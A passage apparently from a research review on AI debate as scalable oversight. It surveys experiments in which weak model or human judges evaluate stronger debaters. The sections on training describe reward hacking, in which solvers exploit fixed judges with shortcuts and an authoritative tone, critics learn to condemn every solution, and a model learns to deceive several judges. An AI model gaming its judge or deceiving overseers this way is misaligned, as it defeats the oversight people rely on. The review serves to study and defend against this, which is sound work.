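These examples make the checking condition plausible, but the five pairings can't establish it. Both conditions hold in the three pairings where debate helped and fail in the other two, so either condition alone could explain the results. The gpt-oss judge also checked far less often in debate than in consultancy, yet its score barely changed. The checking rates come from labels Claude Opus gave to samples of verdicts, and no human verified those labels.

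The lifts may have come from the judge simply copying the critic. In the successful pairings, the judge's score in debate ended up within about 3 points of the critic's own score, as it would if the judge were copying. The lift would then equal the critic's advantage. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 follow-up by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports signs of this. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because the questions critics get wrong are harder. Even so, the researchers conclude that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's answers much of the time, despite instructions to verify everything.

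This seems to conflict with the 98% checking rate, but that rate covers only correct verdicts, and a judge can write out a check without letting it affect the verdict. If judges mostly copy a better critic, the safety of debate depends on the critic's honesty.

### The same debates before a stronger judge

Elasky and colleagues also took the programming debates between Qwen3.5-122B debaters and replaced only the judge. The original judge was Qwen3.5-35B, and the new one was the same model as the debaters. The table gives macro-F1 scores:

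| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Solution and the proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The new judge was more capable and had no general capability gap with the debaters. If either the gap or the judge's level had been limiting the result, the debate score should have gone up, but it hardly changed. This fits Irving and colleagues' suggestion that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' capability becomes the limit. It also fits the possibility that both judges copied the same critic, because they would then get the same score.

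Lift fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points, but only because the stronger judge was much better without a critic. Looking at lift alone could therefore give the false impression that replacing the judge had damaged the debates. The two rows with a critic also show that one critique did as well as a full debate, so the later speeches added no measurable benefit.

Part of the original lift came from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test. The 35B judge sometimes responded by inventing bugs. In one debate, the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it for a bug that the previous line of code prevented. With simpler instructions, this judge's score in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774 and the lift halved to 7.3 points. With the 122B judge, the simpler instructions left a lift of 1.9 points, which was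 not significant. The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format, so no single set of instructions gives a fair baseline for all judges.

Both of these judges are probably above any minimum level. Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the much weaker Qwen3-4B judge with a newer model of similar size, which could have shown what happens when a judge rises above the minimum. The new judge got stuck repeating itself so often that they left out its results.

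### The threshold hypothesis

*When does debate help a weak judge?* proposes that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above a capability threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) credits Irving and Askell with suggesting earlier, in 2019, that judges need a minimum level of capability before debate can usefully amplify it. On this view, weakening the debaters would narrow the gap but would not help a judge below the threshold.

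An earlier study with weaker models seemed to support this. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako used GPT-5-nano to judge GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B to judge Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. The judges did especially badly in programming debates when both GPT-5-mini proposers were wrong, recognising this in 11% of debates, compared with 62% of consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako blamed the judges' weakness, arguing that plausible arguments convinced the judges too easily.

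In their later paper, Elasky and colleagues attribute the high rate of accepted wrong answers in programming to ambiguous problems and faulty tests. They reviewed the 1,140 tasks in the original programming collection and found problems with 57%. In one, the instructions said to count both the first and last day of a period, but the test expected one day fewer. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge accepted their programs, so the test counted all three as wrong. Faulty tests can't explain the results on logic puzzles, though, where a GPT-5-nano judge was right 72.6% of the time in debates with one proposer and 78.0% in the matching consultancies.

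Other weak judges fit the pattern. Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge gained nothing from debate, even when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Carro and colleagues report that their weaker model judges did not correct their judgments through debate.

The June update adds three pairings on olympiad mathematics. The table again gives macro-F1:

| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
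|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate significantly helped the two stronger judges compared with consultancy, which brings the number of pairings with a clear benefit to five of eight. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, and the Qwen3-4B judge did better that way. Consultancy had made the judges too ready to agree, and much of debate's advantage came from avoiding this. Only the larger Qwen pairing gained from the debate itself.

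The gpt-oss pairing is also hard to explain with a single threshold, because the same judge benefited from the same debaters in mathematics but not in programming. Elasky and colleagues say that the threshold depends on the domain. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis much less useful for prediction, because any failure could mean that the judge was below the threshold unless someone can measure it before running the debates.

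The mathematics results also call for some caution. Elasky and colleagues originally left mathematics out because a solution could reach the right answer through bad reasoning. The judge has to rule on the final answer, so a critic that correctly exposes a bad step may lead the judge to reject a right answer. The researchers later found the same problem in recent olympiad questions that the models were unlikely to have memorised.

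It is clearer when a judge is too capable to benefit from debate than when it is too weak. A judge that already recognises mistakes as well as the critic does has little to gain, whatever its general capability. Developers can compare the two directly on a small set of questions whose answers they know, and Elasky and colleagues recommend doing so before using debate to reward a model. They also recommend reading some of the verdicts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

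### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael raised two objections to this work in a comment on the post. One is that macro-F1 can favour a judge that accepts and rejects in balanced numbers, even if it can't tell right from wrong. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who accepts half of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who accepts 90% at random gets about 0.40. Because consultancy makes judges agree more often, some of debate's gain could be an effect of the metric.

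Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on programming. Random judges with the same acceptance rates as the real ones would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, and this difference accounts for about 1 point of the 14-point lift. They also used Youden's J, which is the share of right solutions the judge accepts plus the share of wrong solutions it rejects, minus one. Any random judge scores zero on this measure. Debate scored significantly higher than consultancy on it in all five pairings where they had reported a benefit.

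Their reply therefore answers the objection about the metric, although the gains look smaller in plain accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five pairings that benefited.

Michael's other objection is that the protocol isn't adversarial. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both debaters can see the reasoning behind its decision. He said that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a model that marks answers with some extra help. He thought researchers should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description. They plan to train models both in this cooperative game and in one where the debaters always compete. In the cooperative game, a proposer and critic who disagreed would be rewarded or penalised according to the verdict. If they agreed, they would be penalised if both were wrong and get nothing otherwise.

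This objection is the more serious one for oversight. A judge that copies a helpful critic appears to do very well in these experiments, but it would also copy one that was trying to mislead it. The results show that a better marker can help a worse one, which is useful for training models on difficult tasks, but they are little evidence of how capable a judge must be when a debater is lying.

### Judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters

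A minimum level is easier to find with a series of judges than with two. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested Qwen3 models of four sizes as judges, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most of the tests involved no debate, and the judge picked the better of two replies.

On a set of 419 comparisons designed to be misleading, the smallest judge was right 46.3% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The 4B judge reached 61.7% and the 32B judge 67.8%. Only the step from 1.7B to 4B improved accuracy significantly after correcting for multiple testing. The same was true on a set of ordinary user preferences, where accuracy rose overall from 62.5% to 68.8%.

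This looks like a threshold followed by a plateau. The plateau reflects the limits of these Qwen3 models rather than the task, since GLM-5.1, a stronger model from another family, scored 90.0% on the misleading comparisons. The minimum level also depends on the questions. On a third set, which had no deliberately misleading replies, the 1.7B judge did about as well as the 32B judge (77.9% and 76.9%). Debates with a capable liar are probably more like the misleading set, so a judge that does well on ordinary comparisons may still be too weak for debate.

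Asking a weak judge several times was no substitute for using a better one. Taking five votes instead of one raised the 1.7B judge's score on the misleading set only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the judge kept making the same mistakes. This is consistent with the Arcadia Alignment result, in which averaging a weak judge's scores helped, because there the judge read a different critique each time. Stronger judges were also less biased, but MiniMax-M2.7, one of the better ones, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the replies.

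In the same study, pairs of judges also argued with each other for up to three rounds before giving a final verdict. When the 1.7B judge argued with one of three much stronger models, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 points between the first round and the last. Pairs from the same model family and pairs of top models gained at most 5 points. Wider gaps came with larger gains, but this may only be because the weak judge adopted the strong judge's view. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, almost exactly the same as GLM-5.1 alone.

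Even that improvement is uncertain. When the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for reply A, and Yang and colleagues have no record of how often this happened. Weak models are more likely to produce unreadable verdicts, so some of the apparent gain could come from the weak judge later answering in the right format.

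## Training debaters against a fixed weak judge

In most of the experiments so far, the models had not been trained against the judge. If a fixed judge sometimes approves a wrong answer because of how a model presents it, the model learns in training to present more wrong answers that way, and the judge keeps approving them. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises but the work doesn't improve.

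The capability gap also grows during training, because the model gets better at the task while the judge stays the same. A single run therefore covers a range of gaps for one judge. But the model also gets better at persuading that particular judge, so if the judge starts making more mistakes, the wider gap may not be the reason.

Best-of-N selection is a milder test than training because it looks for the most convincing argument on one question at a time. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its best-of-N experiments can't show whether a model would learn a trick that works on every question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind found signs that training teaches such tricks. When the team trained models on only a fifth of its mathematics problems, the models' gains in convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than their gains in solving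 problems. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

In a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team suspects that strong training will find flaws in any fixed judge, "no matter how intelligent", unless something prevents it. If so, a better judge only delays the problem. Debate might prevent it because the opponent keeps improving even though the judge doesn't.

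### Debaters less capable than their judge

Anthropic's 2023 training experiment found no clear trend in judge accuracy. The first success came a year later, when Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate stories that the judge couldn't see. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, partly to stop it from siding with consultants too readily.

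Arnesen and colleagues had the model write two versions of each speech, scored each version by how confident the judge was in the speaker's side at the end of the debate, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. After this training, the model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate in debates between identical copies of the model. A consultant trained in a similar way persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

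Debate's advantage over consultancy had little to do with debaters replying to each other. Averaged over training, the judge was right 68% of the time in consultancy and 77% in debate. It was right 75% of the time when it read two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case. Debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story after training as before, so better access to the text probably explains much of the improvement.

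The trained debaters' success carried over almost perfectly to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained against. The consultants' success carried over much less well, which suggests they had learned what worked on the particular judge they trained against.

However, the judge in this experiment, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the debaters. Its only disadvantage was that it could not see the story, so the experiment tested an information gap rather than a weak judge.

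### A model that overtakes its judge

In the DeepMind experiment, published in August 2026, the team hid no text from the judge. They trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a well-known American school mathematics competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed. Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

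The team compared three procedures:

- In the solo version, a solver writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- In the critic version, a critic attacks the solution before the judge decides.
- In the rebuttal version, the solver also replies to the critic.

One model plays both solver and critic, and training improves it in both roles. The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes go to the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. Nobody assigns the solver an answer, so it can always argue for the one it believes. To approximate an upper limit on what the judge could achieve, the team also trained a solver with a program in place of the judge that checks the solver's answer against the true one.

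To track the judge, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth:

correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. TN and FP are the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Here is an invented judge before and after a model learns to exploit it:

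| Invented judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| After | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |

Accuracy falls by only 11 points because most of the solutions are right and the judge accepts nearly all of them. The correlation falls by more than half, which better reflects how weakly the judge's approval now indicates that a solution is right.

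In the solo version, the correlation fell steadily. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then declined. Its solutions came to rely on unjustified shortcuts and an authoritative tone, and the judge checked the solutions less and less. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the correlation held steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy reached a plateau instead of falling. These were the peak accuracies on the held-back problems:

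| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, solo version | 72.6% |
| Judge, critic version | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers beat the solo version by 4.7 points, and debate beat it by 2.1, so debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on a weak judge.

Two points is a small gain, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is too high because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison also rests on only three solo runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers.

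The plateau matters more because developers who need a judge can't tell when to stop training. The team could locate each run's peak only because it had the true answers, which those developers don't have. In the solo version, they would probably train past the peak and end up below 72.6%. Debate trains the solver more slowly, since only half of each batch improves it and the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter.

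The gap in this experiment was also modest. At its peak, the debate-trained solver was only 8 points ahead of the judge on these problems. The results show that debate can protect a judge while a model overtakes it, but not how long that protection would last as the model pulled further ahead.

### A weaker judge and one more turn

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. In the solo version, the solver exploited the weakened judge much sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, but the weakened judge's correlation still held up much worse than the standard judge's had with a critic.

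When a rebuttal was added, the weakened judge with a critic led to nearly the same solver accuracy as the standard judge with a critic alone. The weakened judge's correlation started lower but declined at about the same rate. The team suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit for the standard judge.

Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals added little without training, but warned that this might not hold during training. The transcripts suggest that a rebuttal mattered here because the weakened judge, when it heard only from a critic, was easily swayed by criticisms the critic had made up. Once the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttals were not well argued, however, and the solver often resorted to emphasis and accusation.

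So a developer can, within limits, make up for a weaker judge with a better protocol. The extra turn shifts some of the judge's work to the stronger model. This helps only if the judge performed poorly without it, and it requires more computation from the debaters.

It is unclear how far the trade extends. The weakened judge was the same model with the same knowledge, but it had less room to think. A judge that couldn't follow a mathematical argument at all might gain nothing from hearing another.

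This experiment changes only the judge, so it can't separate the effect of the judge's level from that of the capability gap. But adding a rebuttal changes neither the level nor the gap, and it restored most of the lost accuracy. A prediction based only on how capable the judge and debaters are would have missed this. In the rating model, a new protocol counts as a new game with its own slopes and intercepts.

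### Why the critics had to be brief

In all of these debates, the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and was penalised for exceeding it. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe longer criticism, a bias that Khan and colleagues also had to restrain.

The critic has an advantage in this game because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, whereas the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. If the critic always wins, the judge rejects every solution, so right and wrong solutions earn the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from.

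Training overrode the instructions given to both the critic and the solver. Early in training, the critic often followed its usual instruction to confirm correct solutions, but by the end it rarely did, because conceding brought it no reward. When the team told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit may force the critic to leave out an explanation that the judge needs. A weaker judge is likely to need more explanation. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* therefore calls finding less restrictive ways to balance the game an essential direction for future work. The paper predicts that critics will exploit the judge in debate training unless something restricts them.

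The team could tell that its unrestricted debates were failing by checking the solver's accuracy against the true answers. Without those answers, it would be harder to choose a suitable limit.

The critic also had trouble persuading the judge of the truth. In a separate experiment that used the true answers for training, a critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict improved only slowly. The team suspects that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or that the judge changed them too rarely. In either case, the judge limited what debate could achieve, because the critic could not get across everything it had learned.

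It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In the team's preliminary runs, a critic that never learned was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did almost as well as one with best-of-ten selection. The two results are compatible if a solver needs long practice to find ways past an unchanging critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics may become useful only after the solver has learned to exploit ordinary ones.

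### When the critic exploits the judge

A smaller project, posted on a forum in 2026, used a similar design, but its judge ended up badly compromised. The project trained Qwen3-30B models on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. As in the DeepMind experiment, the solver's final accuracy fell between the results of solo training and training on true answers.

In debates with four turns, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it had found a mistake. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the same thing happened more slowly and to a lesser extent. These findings are preliminary because they come from single runs.

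The solver could improve despite these bad verdicts because training depends on differences in reward. Suppose the critic sways the judge so strongly that right solutions get only 20% of the judge's votes and wrong ones get 5%. The solver still gets more reward for being right. Something similar happened in one of DeepMind's runs with the weakened judge. The team told both solver and critic to mislead, and the judge's verdicts got worse, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same as in an ordinary debate.

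*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* names the difficulty of the problems as a key difference between the two projects, though the DeepMind team says it can't fully explain why debate kept its own judge stable. The forum project's model could already solve most of its problems and recognise correct solutions. The DeepMind team thinks this is why the project limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (a little over 500 words), to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and finding mistakes. This could account for the different outcomes, because a critic with a lot to learn can win more often by getting better at mathematics, while one that already spots most mistakes can improve mainly by becoming more aggressive.

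Critique length may also have mattered. The forum project's critics could write several times as much as DeepMind's, and DeepMind's critics came to dominate when their critiques had no length limit. The forum project blamed the design of its game, in which the critic always gained from a rejection and always had the last word. DeepMind's critic version has both features and stayed stable, so they can't be the whole explanation.

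### Judge level against the gap, without debate

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, directly tested whether a judge's own capability or the capability gap between judge and model determines how quickly the model exploits the judge. Wang trained two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems without debate, against fixed judges with up to 8 billion parameters.

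The most informative comparison involves two pairings. AUC, in the table, is the chance that a judge scores a random right solution above a random wrong one:

| | 0.5B model, 3B judge | 1.5B model, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy at the start | 33% | 61% |
| Judge's AUC at the start | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Wrong answers accepted at the start | 27% | 22% |
| Wrong answers accepted late in training | 86% | 54% |
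| Steps until the model had half fooled the judge | 26 | 90 |

"Half fooled" means that the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. The 7B judge, the better of the two, took about three and a half times as long as the 3B judge to become half fooled, even though it had a smaller lead over its model. If the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge.

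Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC ended up less badly fooled. The capability gap was more weakly linked to how badly judges were fooled, and that link could have been due to chance. But Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. A judge's size also didn't reliably predict its resistance. Against the same 0.5B model, three judges from different families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended up accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of its wrong answers.

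These results suggest that judge level matters, but they come mainly from judges at least as capable as the model they judged. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved about as many problems as that model, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is far more capable than its judge.

A model can learn to exploit a judge more capable than itself. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of correct judgment and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models easily exploited the judges that gave a score without reasoning first, including one with 14 billion parameters. Another model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, was trained against a reasoning judge half its size. gpt-oss-120b also rated this model's replies highly, but because the model had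 learned to write replies that deceived both judges, and GPT-4.1 as well.

For tasks without checkable answers, the DeepMind team suggests training with a small judge and measuring success with a more powerful one. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, that measurement would have counted a deceptive model as a success.

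## Human judges, and people and models judging the same debates

Nearly all the judges so far have been language models, but debate is meant to help people. In 2023, Michael and colleagues ran one of the first experiments in which debate helped human judges. The debaters were also people, because the models of the time argued badly, and they stood in for more skilful future AI systems.

### Expert debaters and hidden stories

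Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read the story and the judge had not. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. In some sessions, GPT-4 argued instead of people. These were the judges' accuracies:

| Who argued | Consultancy | Debate |
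|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

Some questions were flawed, so the best achievable score was probably about 92.5%. The difference between debate and consultancy was significant with human debaters but not with GPT-4, which used less than half as much evidence from the story as the human debaters did. GPT-4 was also bad at misleading judges, who were right in 87% of consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did.

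Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes, some of which had more than one cause. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. The scoring may have encouraged judges to stop early, because each extra round lowered their score. A judge who gave the right answer a probability of 84% had to reach about 87% in the next round to keep the same score.

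In consultancy, the most common problem was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a lying consultant, which happened in 52% of mistakes. More attentive judges would avoid some of the mistakes in debates, but in consultancy even an attentive judge has to guess what the consultant is hiding.

These judges had unusual advantages. Many had years of debating experience, and they learned the right answer after every debate, so they could improve with practice. They also had no opinions about the stories beforehand.

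### People judging debates about science

Carro and colleagues tested people without those advantages in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions on ten subjects in science and technology, each writing three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were not allowed to look anything up.

Each question had a true statement and a false one. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had merely funded research and lost interest. One debater cited Concorde, which was already flying passengers, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

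Before the debate, the experimenters asked each person a general question about the subject, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They balanced the groups so that roughly half of the judges held the false general belief. The judges then answered the specific question before and after the debate.

The five experiments had 507 participants, but the main result comes from the 92 people who judged a debate alone. Another 80 questioned a consultant:

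| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The low starting accuracy is largely a result of the design. The experimenters made sure that many people in the study held the false general beliefs, and the false statements fitted those beliefs, so these people usually chose wrongly.

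The improvement in debate was statistically significant, but the final score was still close to chance. Of the 92 answers, 53 were right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Judges with a false general belief kept the average down, because they ended below 50% even after gaining 24 points.

Two other groups also judged debates alone before discussing them. With these groups included, accuracy across all 324 judges rose from 48% to 59%, which is clearly better than guessing. The gain is 10 points instead of 16, so the group of 92 probably started unusually low by chance.

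Debate's advantage over consultancy was that it led fewer judges to abandon a right answer. Of the judges who started with the right answer, 11% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 44% after a consultancy. Debate did not correct more mistakes, since 35% of the judges who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one after a debate and 41% did after a consultancy. Consultancy also raised judges' average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly.

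After a debate, judges' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time. Carro and colleagues also sorted judges into groups of three after the fact. The majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy.

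No outside expert checked the statements. A well-informed person could reasonably dispute one of the general beliefs labeled "true", that 3D printing has made it possible to manufacture human organs.

### The same debates before models

The experimenters also gave the debates to eight weaker models:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
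| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The three small models at the bottom all lost about ten points or more.

Gemma's collapse came from a bias toward the argument it read first, which it chose about 70% of the time, almost regardless of which argument was true. It was right 67.7% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama had a similar bias, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. Gemma also stayed more than 90% confident throughout, so its confidence did not reveal the problem.

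The models started out far more accurate than the people, probably because most of the facts were in their training data. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues planted beliefs in the models by telling each model judge to hold either the true or the false general belief. In the small models, they also altered the internal activity directly. The planted beliefs lowered the large models' starting accuracy to about 50%.

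When models judged with planted beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but it did not significantly change the accuracy of the other three large models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when its planted belief was false, whereas the accuracy of people with false beliefs rose from 20% to 44%.

A planted belief is very different from a real one, though. The model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. If it stuck to a false belief, it may have been following the first of those instructions. The people were free to change their minds, and they weren't very sure of their answers to begin with.

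Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the capability gap is neither too narrow nor too wide. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters in capability to benefit, and the small models may be too weak to follow them. But the human judges benefited even though their gap was presumably the widest.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that the people started with lower accuracy, so they had much more room to improve. Their accuracy rose the most, but it still ended up lower than that of every model except Gemma.

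### Judges with strong opinions

Unlike mirror molecules, vaccines are a subject on which many people have firm views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited as judges 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines didn't work. Two copies of GPT-4o debated specific claims, citing sources that the judge couldn't open. The judge could question the debaters.

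| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% to 56% | 64% to 71% |
| Sceptical | 59% to 64% | 62% to 69% |
| All | 61% to 60% | 63% to 70% |

Debate helped both groups of judges by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that its advantage over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15 points, but it was larger for them because consultancy had harmed them.

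As in the science debates, consultancy was harmful mainly to judges who started with the right answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, these judges kept the right one only 49% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favours debate. All 68 people did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges had more practice and were probably better judges to begin with. This can't easily explain why their accuracy rose during the debates, but it could explain some of the 10-point difference between debate and consultancy.

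Rahman and colleagues also compared a strong and a weak model, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, as judges of strong and weak persuaders. In consultancy, GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while both kinds of consultant influenced Qwen equally. Both judges' accuracy rose a lot when the consultant was right and fell a lot when it was wrong. Debate made their accuracy more stable, especially Qwen's.

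For Qwen, then, a wider capability gap made little difference in consultancy, but only because even a weak persuader could sway it. With just two judges, this is at most weak evidence that the effect of the gap depends on the judge's level.

### Confirmation bias and rhetoric

Debate relies on judges giving good objections proper weight. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs, could prevent this. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether help from a model could overcome it.

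In one experiment, 106 people each got 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list didn't help, as people who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer without doing any research. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some participants took their failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its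 suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

This experiment had no debate, and an opposing debater might have pointed out the contradictions that people missed. A pilot study with 192 people came closer to a debate by giving some of them an argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time. Reading both sides may have helped a little, but people were still less accurate than the model alone.

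Recchia and colleagues add that they know of no published test in which human judges using an oversight protocol beat people who consulted a frontier model that chose its own answer, a harder baseline than the usual consultant. They also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with an AI assistant had outperformed both the assistant and people working alone. On factual questions, people did best when they talked to the assistant least. They may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest, which would give them good scores without any oversight of the model on difficult questions.

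Rhetoric can also mislead judges during a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective puzzle. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to its opening facts. Together, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The experiment was too small to establish the effect of any single trick.

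Liu and colleagues kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six test models, so the average effect of such rhetoric may be smaller than the one they measured. But the debaters followed a fixed procedure and had no information about the judge, so a model trained against human judges might learn more effective rhetoric.

### What makes one person a better judge than another

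No published study appears to relate people's reasoning scores, training or calibration to their accuracy in judging debates between AI systems. Existing experiments provide only partial evidence.

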